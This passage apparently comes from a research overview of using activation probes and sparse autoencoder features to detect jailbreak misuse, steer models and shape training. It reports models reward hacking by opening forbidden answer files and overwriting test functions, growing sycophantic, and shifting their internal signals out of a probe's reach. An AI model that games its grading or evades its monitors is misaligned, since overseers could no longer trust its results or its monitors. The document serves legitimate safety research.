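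Training on long prompts largely solves the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because the activations don't fit in the chips' memory. A cheaper alternative is to use the maximum score instead of the average, so that harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. But in a harmless prompt of a million tokens, any one of them could score high by accident. One probe of this type missed almost no long attacks but flagged 8% of harmless long prompts, and another flagged 82% of them.

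The design that the team selected for further experiments is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within each run of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest of these averages:

score = maximum over t of (αₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + αₜvₜ) / (αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ)

Here v is a token's score and α is the weight the probe gives it. The full version has ten sets of learned weights. A ten-token window is short enough that a million tokens of code can't dilute the request, and long enough that one odd token usually can't trigger an alarm. The table compares this probe with some alternatives, including Gemini itself prompted to act as an LLM judge.

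| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
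| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On that measure, the selected probe comes close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. For the "disguised" column, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as a natural part of a story. The probe missed 42% of these rewritten attacks, twice as many as Flash. They say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

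These results come from test sets, many of them synthetic. Kramár and colleagues write that the findings informed the deployment in Gemini, but they give no detection or false alarm rates from the live service. They also didn't include an SAE probe, so the comparison shows how well probes on raw activations can perform but doesn't rule out that an SAE would have helped.

### Why most flags are wrong

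That weighting penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic heavily because almost all traffic is harmless. Suppose a monitor catches 93% of malicious sessions, has a false positive rate of 5.5%, and watches 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 93 of the malicious sessions, along with 5.5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is about 5,495. Fewer than 2% of those roughly 5,588 flags are correct.

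No operator could block users on that basis, and reviewing thousands of flags by hand to find 93 real cases would be slow and expensive. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected did much better, flagging 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and catching 91% of short attacks. On the same traffic, it would still produce about 700 false flags and 91 correct ones, so roughly one flag in nine would be right.

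Developers build cascades because a second check can remove most false flags while reading only a small share of the traffic. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier reads only the 5,588 flagged sessions, confirms 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 84 real cases and 55 false ones remain, so about six in ten flags are correct, and the slower classifier has read under 6% of the traffic.

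The second stage never receives the seven malicious sessions that the first stage missed, so the first stage needs a low threshold. The 1% figure applies only to harmless sessions that the first stage has already flagged. If both stages tend to flag the same harmless sessions, the second will remove far fewer of them, so a cascade works best when its stages make different mistakes.

### The cascades at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

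Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that combines a probe with an LLM judge. It passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to the judge. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

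Anthropic designed its cascade to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. It targets requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a version as ready for production. In that version, a linear probe scores Claude's activations during every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the work on probes, was also the first author of one of the 2023 papers that introduced SAEs for language models.

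This probe is harder to train because it has to judge an exchange while Claude is still writing, but the training labels only mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. If two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question and one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, because the identical text has one harmful and one harmless label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token in proportion to e raised to its current score, so a token that scores 4 counts nearly 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. Training then concentrates on the suspicious part of the dangerous exchange rather than the opening, and heavily penalises any confident false alarm in the harmless one.

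They also smooth the scores, over 16 tokens during training and with a running average in use. Running averages solve the problem that Wilhelm and colleagues' reward-hacking monitor had with short episodes. If the ten high-scoring tokens in the earlier 200-token example came in a row, a running average that gives each new token a weight of one tenth would pass 0.5 at the seventh, in time to stop the answer.

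The probe alone did better than the smallest of Anthropic's separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the system. It nearly matched the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe's scores also agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the smallest classifier's scores did. A cascade needs this lower agreement, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured agreement on attempted attacks, and the number of false flags depends on agreement on harmless traffic.

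They then ran the whole system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared 99% of them, leaving 0.05% of all exchanges flagged. These shares resemble the invented example above, but there is no breakdown of the flagged exchanges into real attacks and false alarms.

The paper calls the December test a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its decisions without acting on them. That is a trial on production data, the third degree of adoption. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, omits the word "shadow" and describes a month of deployment with a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, whereas the paper's figure covers all queries. The paper also says that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", which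 could refer to the live service or just to the test set-up. The trial is well documented, and routine operation seems likely but isn't clearly stated.

Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the non-profit FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the defence. The main robustness result, one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, comes from Anthropic's own programme. The traffic figures are also Anthropic's, as is the summary's estimate that the system would add roughly 1% to computing costs on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The previous generation added about 24%.

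### Probes for cyber misuse, and what nobody yet monitors

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it announced Claude Opus 4.6 with six new cybersecurity probes for tracking different kinds of misuse. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote the same day that the probes measure activations as the model writes its response, and that Anthropic was changing its enforcement procedures to use them. This suggests that the probes were in routine use from launch, with consequences for at least some users. Automatic blocking was still only a possibility, and Carlini and colleagues warned that it would interfere with some legitimate security research. They gave no accuracy figures and didn't describe the probes' design. Fortune (2026) reported the new monitoring based on Anthropic's own account.

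Smaller companies are trying similar methods. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security firm, has compared a classifier that uses Llama 3.1 8B's activations with two ready-made guard models and with the same Llama model prompted as a judge. The comparison used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless requests. The caution about Dataiku's SAE tool applies here too.

The probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all used to detect misuse by users. Probes on raw activations have also made some progress in detecting deception by the model itself. Kramár and colleagues cite *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, among the evidence that probes can reliably detect deceptive intent. Misuse is easier to monitor because experts can read a prompt and agree that it asks for help with an attack. Labelled examples of deception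 are much harder to get because someone has to establish what the model was trying to do. A method that finds concepts without labels might therefore be more useful for detecting deception, but nearly all head-to-head tests so far have used tasks with good labels.

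## Can features be used to adjust a model's answers while it runs?

Unlike monitoring, live steering changes a model's answers, without changing the prompt or the weights. Developers can already change answers by rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning the model on examples, so steering with SAE latents is worth adopting only if it improves on these methods. No production system is publicly known to steer this way, although a developer could do so without announcing it.

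### Changing one latent

An engineer first picks a layer that has an SAE and then a latent, usually by searching the labels. As the model runs, the encoder turns the layer's activation x into latents, and the steering code replaces the chosen latent's value z with a new value z′ before decoding. Goodfire then adds the reconstruction error back in, so that whatever the SAE failed to capture stays as it was. All the other latents cancel out, which leaves a simple formula:

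x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

Here d is the latent's dictionary direction. The remaining layers continue from x′ instead of x. Some implementations leave out the error term, so the model loses information even if the latent doesn't change.

The choice of z′ determines the kind of steering. Suppose the latent has the value 2 on one token and 0 on the next. Adding 3 to the latent moves both activations by 3 along d. Fixing the latent at 5, or clamping it, moves the first by 3 and the second by 5. Halving the latent, which suppresses it partially, moves the first by −1 and doesn't change the second, because the latent is already 0 there. Full suppression sets the latent to 0 on every token.

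The engineer also has to choose a strength, often as a multiple of the highest value the latent reaches on ordinary text. A strength that is too low has no visible effect, and one that is too high makes the text incoherent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a latent for "hair". At a well-chosen strength, the model continued a story with a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess", but at a high strength it only repeated the word "hair".

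Finding a usable latent takes some trial and error. Goodfire found that some latents were easy to steer with while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one latent, but preventing a behaviour often meant turning down several latents, because an SAE can contain multiple latents that respond to similar text.

### Golden Gate Claude and Ember

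The best-known example of steering is a playful research demonstration that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to its *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Because members of the public could talk to the model, the demonstration counts as a brief trial on live traffic. It showed convincingly that a latent can control a model's behaviour, but it did not show that this control is useful.

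Goodfire tried to turn the same operation into a service called Ember, which it launched in December 2024. Developers could search the latents of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and change their values. They could then save the result as a variant of the model, according to Goodfire's *Quickstart*. A mode called Auto Steer used a short description to suggest which latents to change and by how much. Developers could also make steering conditional, for example by increasing a refusal latent only when the model's activations suggested a jailbreak. Goodfire removed latents associated with harmful content before the launch.

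In its launch post for Ember, Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the early users. It said some early partners were using steering to improve safety scores, but not which partners or whether any of this work reached a product. Rakuten's later deployment doesn't use steering, and Haize Labs worked with Goodfire on finding weaknesses in models. There is no public evidence that anyone used Ember to steer answers beyond trials.

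The service seems to have ended. By April 2025 Goodfire described Ember as a general-purpose interpretability platform and the Llama service as an early application of it. Goodfire's February 2026 notice that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API also appears on *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the post that presented the larger of the two Llama models. According to a third-party directory, API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, the company is consolidating this work in a newer platform called Silico. Developers can still steer the same models themselves using the SAEs that Goodfire published in January 2025. Neuronpedia, a public interpretability site, also offers steering through its own API.

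In the Latent Space interview, Myra Deng said that steering with Ember, Goodfire's first API, had fallen short of prompting and fine-tuning, so the company rethought its approach. This is fairly strong evidence, since a vendor has an incentive to claim the opposite. In the same interview, her colleague Mark Bissell steered Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, into using Gen Z slang while it worked on a codebase. The model could still call its tools, so steering can work on a very large model without breaking it. But when the conversation turned to production uses, Deng said it wasn't clear what the product would be.

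### Early tests on bias and refusal

The first careful measurements date from late 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely fell at strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. These limits were about the same for all 29 features.

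Some latents did roughly what their labels suggested. Setting a latent for multiple perspectives and balance to 5 reduced measured age bias by 17%, but overall bias by only about 3%. Others had surprising effects. Raising a latent labelled as awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. An anti-abortion latent increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. The labels described the text that activated each latent, which did not reliably predict what the latent did. In a small comparison, prompts gave about as much control as steering, with similar side effects.

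Refusal is a more practical target. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often. They recorded which latents were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Then they fixed candidate latents at a high value and kept the one that increased refusals most consistently. The table compares two strengths of this latent with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering.

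| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent fixed at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent fixed at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering clearly made the model refuse more, but at the higher setting it also refused two thirds of the safe prompts and got most of the maths wrong. The system prompt was much less effective against these unsafe prompts but barely affected the model's abilities. It did better than steering against attacks spread over several turns, cutting their average success rate from 56% to 29%, while fixing the latent at 12 cut it to 33%. However, it caused more refusals than either steering setting on a second set of safe prompts, which were written to sound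 dangerous ("How can I kill a Python process?").

The steered model scored lower because it gave more wrong answers; O'Brien and colleagues found no case of it refusing a test question. When they steered with a latent for Western philosophy, which has nothing to do with safety, scores in some cases fell even further. The steering method therefore seems to have caused the drop, rather than a conflict between safety and ability. A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

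One remedy is to steer only when a classifier flags the prompt as suspicious, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest and Goodfire's Ember offered. Goodfire claimed that its version made a model much more resistant to jailbreaks without affecting performance, but the launch post gives no scores for general ability. If the classifier misses an attack, the model answers without steering.

### AxBench and its replies

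These studies each looked at one kind of behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a dozen methods on hundreds of concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (a), following the user's instruction (b) and reading fluently (c). The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer that gets 2, 1 and 2 points has an overall score of 1.5, and an answer that gets zero points on any of the three has an overall score of zero. A method therefore can't score well if its answers constantly mention the concept but ignore the question.

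Prompting had the best average score, at 0.894, followed by several kinds of fine-tuning, including LoRA, which trains a small adapter and scored 0.615. SAE latents scored 0.165, lower than one of the simplest steering vectors, the difference between average activations on two sets of examples, which scored 0.239. The team's own method, ReFT-r1, was the only steering method that came close to fine-tuning. It learns a direction from labelled examples and scored 0.543.

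The comparison wasn't entirely even, because most of the rival methods trained on 144 examples per concept while the SAE method used none. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the SAE latents' own labels, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. They acknowledge that many of these labels were shallow and that this partly explains the poor result. But when latents were chosen instead by how well they detected the concept in the training examples, the score fell slightly to 0.157.

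Arad and colleagues think the problem is that a latent that detects a concept may do little to produce it. One latent in an early layer of Gemma responded strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Latents with a clear effect on the output were mostly in later layers, and few latents both detected and produced a concept well.

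Their test for a useful latent takes little compute. They first find the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most, by passing that direction straight through the model's final output step. Then they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly, and measure how likely those tokens are to come next. Latents with a low score are poor candidates for steering. The table shows how filtering them out changes AxBench scores for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

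| Method | Concepts from layer 20 | Concepts from layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tune | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering the latents helps, but probably less than the two- to threefold improvement Arad and colleagues report. That figure is correct relative to the original AxBench scores, but their unfiltered latents also beat those scores, presumably because they applied the steering differently. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain was present without filtering. The filtered scores also seem to cover only the concepts whose latents passed the test, while the scores for rival methods cover all of them. Prompting still scores about twice as high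 as steering with the filtered latents.

Later work supports the idea that the choice of latent matters. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, bring SAE steering close to LoRA's AxBench score by selecting and labelling latents with a supervised method. This improves on the 2025 result, but it requires labels, and not needing them was much of the appeal of SAE steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour often aren't the best ones for steering it. The 2024 and early 2025 results therefore understate what SAE steering can do, but none of this later work shows it beating a good prompt on AxBench.

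### Turning concepts down

Suppression may suit SAEs better than amplification. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to remove concepts from Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1 by suppressing either SAE latents or the models' own neurons. With partial suppression, the latents gave more precise control than the neurons. The team's new method, APP, adjusts the suppression using a latent's typical values when each concept is present. It removed concepts effectively with the smallest increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

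This makes sense given the steering formula, because partial suppression only moves a latent towards zero, while strong amplification pushes it far above its normal range. But neurons are a weak baseline because they are often polysemantic. It would be more useful to know whether latents remove a concept better than a prompt or fine-tuning does.

One favourable result comes from the narrow task of stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact codes for matching text patterns) in its programs. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Adam Karvonen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do this. No other method they tested suppressed the expressions better without doing more damage elsewhere. The task is narrow because the unwanted output is easy to recognise and the rest of the model's behaviour can stay the same.

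### Compared with a prompt or a fine-tune

In November 2024, Goodfire made the commercial case for steering in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. A developer can adjust a latent by degrees to make answers slightly or much more concise, and a company with ten groups of customers could use ten settings instead of ten prompts. Goodfire recommended fine-tuning for adding new knowledge, since steering can only draw on what the model already contains.

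Being able to adjust a latent's strength is an advantage, but it makes testing harder. Anyone can read a prompt and see what it is meant to do, whereas a latent's label may be wrong even about the direction of its effect. Three latents with ten possible strengths each give 1,000 combinations, and a setting that is safe for one latent may not be safe when another is also adjusted. A fine-tune takes more work at the start, but it produces one fixed model to test. Prompts and fine-tunes can also have side effects, so developers have to check the model's general ability whichever method they choose.

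For most purposes, a developer should try a prompt first. Steering is worth considering for small adjustments to tone or length, or for suppressing one easily recognised kind of output when prompting fails. Any damage steering does to the answers also matters less when no user will read them, such as during training or a pre-release audit.

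## Can features shape what a model learns in training?

Live steering lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. When a feature-level tool shapes training instead, the effect is stored in the model's weights, so users can run the model without extra code. Developers have good reason to want this, because the reward in training is for good answers and mostly doesn't depend on how the model reached them. In a well-known example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a chest X-ray classifier can score well by looking for the drain and then miss the patients who still need one.

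Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this problem underspecification in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, which Goodfire released on 5 November 2026. The intended solution and an unintended one fit the training data equally well. A developer who can locate the unwanted concept inside the model has four ways to favour the intended solution. They can train the model with the concept deleted from its activations, train it with more of the concept added, penalise it for relying on the concept, or give it a reward that depends on what a probe detects.

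### Deleting or adding a concept during fine-tuning

The first two methods are steering, applied while the model learns and switched off afterwards. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. At a chosen layer, it removes whatever part of the activation x lies along the unwanted concept's direction v, which has length one:

x′ = x − (x·v)v

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (2, 1), then x·v is 2 and x′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The later layers can't get the concept from that direction, so fine-tuning has to improve the answers in some other way. The direction can come from an SAE latent or from a difference of averages, as in simple steering vectors.

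Fel and colleagues compared their method with deletion on photographs of birds. In their training set, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so a model could predict the labels from the background alone. After ordinary training, the image model DINOv2 was right only 51.6% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, about as good as guessing. Deleting the background direction nearly solved the problem when the team froze DINOv2 and trained only a classifier on top of it.

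Deletion worked less well when all of DINOv2 was trained. At a middle layer, it did worse than the penalties described below, which scored 86 to 94% on the worst combination. The weakness was clearer in a small artificial network. The best possible accuracy without the unwanted feature was about 65%, but the network still scored 80% after many rounds of deletion, so it was evidently still using the feature.

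Preventative steering does the opposite and adds the unwanted direction:

x′ = x + αv

Developers can limit how much of a trait a model learns by adding that trait's direction to its activations during training. Suppose the training examples are full of flattery, and the model would imitate them best if its activations measured 5 along the flattery direction, but they start at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the missing 3. If the developer adds 3 during training, the weights change little in response to the flattery, and the activations return to about 2 when the developer stops adding it. Adding 5 would bring the total to 7, so training would push the weights' own contribution below 2. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic's study of character traits in language models. A persona vector is a steering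 vector for one such trait.

### Penalising what an answer relies on

A penalty leaves the activations alone and changes the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × average of ν²

Here ν measures how much the concept contributes to the output on one example, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The version that did best in Goodfire's sycophancy test is

ν = (g·v)(x·v)

where g lists how fast the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. Suppose an X-ray classifier's score is 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂, where x₂ stands for the drain. If x₂ is 2, then ν is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the penalty is 0.64λ. Training can lower it by shrinking the weight of 0.4, and the classifier can still represent the drain. That is often what a developer wants. A model that screens job applications may have to register an applicant's gender to read the letter correctly, but it shouldn't base its score on it.

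In 2025, Xuansheng Wu and colleagues used an earlier penalty of this kind, which they called self-regularisation, directly on SAE latents to stop text classifiers from relying on unwanted ones. Their work is unrelated to AxBench.

Fel and colleagues used an SAE to find the concept to penalise. Their training set had 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 with neither. They trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the activations of a medical image model, kept the 120 latents that best separated the two groups, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate how spurious each one looked. In one version, Claude looked for tubes and drains. In the other, it looked for anything that wasn't itself evidence of a collapsed lung, and also found heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers then used the highest-rated latents to sort the X-rays into two groups, and calculated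 the directions to penalise from the differences between the groups' activations.

Ordinary training scored 33.3% on the worst combination of lung and drain, and training on balanced data scored 56.0%. Several SAE-guided penalties matched or beat the balanced score, even though they were built without drain labels. This supports Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts. But each combination had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a single run's score by four points, and 56% is still far too low for clinical use. The team also trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen image model.

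The sycophancy test is closer to how developers train chatbots. Blank and colleagues (2026) found that the open model OLMo 3 became much more sycophantic during a stage called DPO, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model factual questions, told it that its answers were wrong, and counted how often it gave in. The training data doesn't obviously explain the increase. Fel and colleagues used an LLM judge, which labeled fewer than 1% of the answers sycophantic, and those were more often the worse answer in a pair than the better one. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely reduced sycophancy.

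The penalty kept sycophancy at about its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of its benchmark gains from DPO. Preventative steering gave moderate results. Data filtering, a sycophancy penalty on the reward and a prompt-based method did no better than training with a lower learning rate. The first penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, which makes this the most convincing experiment in the paper.

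Other formulas for ν that worked well on bird photographs failed on sycophancy, so a developer can't assume that a good setting for one task will suit another. The choice of direction also affects accuracy. With the image model frozen, penalising the difference between average activations gave about 90% accuracy on the worst bird group, compared with about 80% for penalising a probe's direction. This is consistent with Arad and colleagues' finding that good detectors often steer poorly.

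### Turning a probe into a reward

Penalties on reliance need access to the model's internal calculations during training. Reinforcement learning allows a simpler approach. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a reward r, and training makes the better ones more likely. In its simplest form, the update is

change in weights ∝ (r − r̄) × ∇ log p

where r̄ is the group's average reward and p is the probability that the model gave to the answer. The reward can come from anywhere, including a probe.

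Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026, used probes to reduce hallucination, the invention of facts, in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Checking a claim properly takes a web search, which is too slow and costly to repeat for every answer in training. Goodfire instead had Gemini 2.5 check one set of claims using web search, then trained probes on the results. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's text and a second predicts which are false. Gemma then writes a correction or withdraws the claim, and two more probes grade that repair to produce the reward used in training.

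The training cost about $2,500 for roughly 360 steps. With Gemini and web search as the judge, the same money would have paid for three to five steps. Hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 test prompts, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 12.5 points came from the repairs themselves, and 35 came from their effect on the rest of the answer, since a model that corrects an early mistake is less likely to build on it. Without training, Gemma with the same probes and repairs achieved a reduction of around 31%. Much of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes after release, so the method is as much a live correction system as a training method.

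Goodfire's November paper used the same idea against reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B to play Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. A separate file contained the target, and the instructions told the model not to open it. For each answer, the team found the token whose activation extended furthest along a direction associated with cheating. They compared that score with the scores of the other answers in the group and subtracted the result from the reward:

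r′ = r − λs

Here s is the number of standard deviations an answer is above the group's average. With λ at its full value of 0.4, an answer with s = 2 loses 0.8, compared with the 1 that a perfect answer earns.

Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The penalty suppressed peeking in about the same time, and the honest solution rate ended at 96 to 98%. A random direction had no effect, so the result depends on the choice of direction. However, the prompt gave a range that contained the target, and the target was always the lowest number in it. A model could therefore get full marks and count as honest by learning this pattern, which is allowed but isn't quite what the game is meant to teach.

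The team then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, again with a forbidden answer file. The model from ordinary Countdown training peeked in 99% of puzzles, compared with 30% before that training. The models trained with the penalty peeked in at most 0.4% and solved 48 to 71% honestly. None of the models had practised on chess. This is good evidence that the effect wasn't limited to one game, but both tasks involved a forbidden answer file, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of cheating.

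### Checking the answer directly

A file log would also show whether the model had opened the forbidden file. Fel and colleagues tried training without the attempts in which it did so, but this worked in only one of three runs. Their main comparison omits the obvious alternative of subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the log shows that the model opened the file, so the experiment doesn't establish that a developer would need a probe for this task.

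*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, reports a small experiment that trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted a particular wrong answer, which was included in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time. A probe separated copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.998), but a one-line check of whether the answer matched the hint made no mistakes. Before the model had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was only 0.565.

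The author then changed the grader so that a bare copy earned no reward, hoping that the model would learn to disguise the copying and the probe would become useful. Instead, the model learned to do the arithmetic. The experiment used one tiny model and single runs, so it doesn't show that disguised cheating is rare. But it suggests that probes are most useful on tasks with no easy check, such as judging whether a biography is accurate or an answer is flattering.

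### Penalties or screening

When a monitor flags an answer during training, the developer can reduce the answer's reward or screen it, which means dropping it from the update so that the model learns nothing from it. Two studies from one project compared the two options and reached different conclusions about probes.

*Steering RL Training* (2025) describes a coding task that Qwen3 4B could pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without intervention, the trained model cheated on about 79% of problems. A penalty based on a probe stopped the cheating in all three runs, while screening out answers with the same probe failed in one. Penalties also prevented cheating more reliably with the other monitors, although inaccurate penalties harmed the model's coding more than inaccurate screening did. Cheating still rose slowly, to 0.9%, when screening used perfect labels, because dropping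 an answer does not discourage similar behaviour.

The follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), was less favourable to penalties. The researchers ran each setting ten times and for twice as many steps, and they trained the probe on other datasets instead of the coding task. Using other datasets is more realistic because a developer rarely has examples of a cheat that the model hasn't learned yet. Most runs ended in cheating despite the penalty. With screening, the model's internal signal remained readable to the probe, though some runs still cheated in ways that the probe had never been able to detect. Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe. With LLM judges, the choice between screening and penalties made no difference.

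The probe's training data may explain much of the disagreement. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs. When they repeated the same runs, the penalty worked perfectly. In seven new runs, the penalty still suppressed cheating, but the model's activations shifted away from what the probe could detect.

Some simple arithmetic shows why an accurate monitor can still fail. In the coding task, code that runs earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns another 3, which the penalty cancels. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, a cheat earns on average

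0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that fails earns 0.5, so a model that can't solve a problem still gains by cheating. A model that solves 35% of problems honestly and is wrongly flagged 10% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. If it solves only 20%, honesty earns 0.8, the same as cheating. This fits another of the study's findings, that easier problems reduce cheating. Without any monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easy ones.

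The team also tested the recommended settings on two tasks where cheating is harder to verify. In the first, the model had to answer patients' questions without simply agreeing with their guesses, and both a probe and an LLM judge reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. In the second, the model had to write biographies without inventing facts, and the judge cut cheating by 86 percentage points but the probe by only 9. The probe's weak result is discouraging because this is the kind of task where a probe should be useful. It also contrasts with Goodfire's result on hallucination, which used probes trained on the model's own fact-checked claims.

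### The objection to training on internal signals

If training penalises an internal signal, the model may stop the behaviour the signal indicates, or it may keep the behaviour while the signal moves to where the probe can no longer detect it. In the second case the developer is worse off than before, with a misbehaving model and a monitor that reports no problem. The training has then reduced monitorability, which is how well an overseer can judge a model's behaviour from signals such as its activations or written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI have treated this risk as a reason to avoid such training. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, a TIME report on the Goodfire paper, Booth calls the practice taboo among some researchers.

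The experiments confirm this risk. In one version of the Countdown test, training could directly adjust the activations that the probe scored. The model stopped peeking, but the original probe's accuracy on a fixed set of examples fell from 98% to 57%, not far above guessing. The low peeking rate would have looked reassuring, even though the probe had become almost useless for detecting peeking if it returned.

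The other versions used the score only as a reward, so training couldn't adjust the probe's inputs directly. In these versions, the original probe kept an accuracy of 87 to 90%, which is much better but still a noticeable loss. Wong and colleagues are more pessimistic, because an ordinary penalty on the reward was enough to make the signal move in their runs. The two teams used different models, tasks and measures, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Nothing yet shows that keeping the probe out of the direct calculation is a sufficient safeguard.

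### Reading a frozen copy

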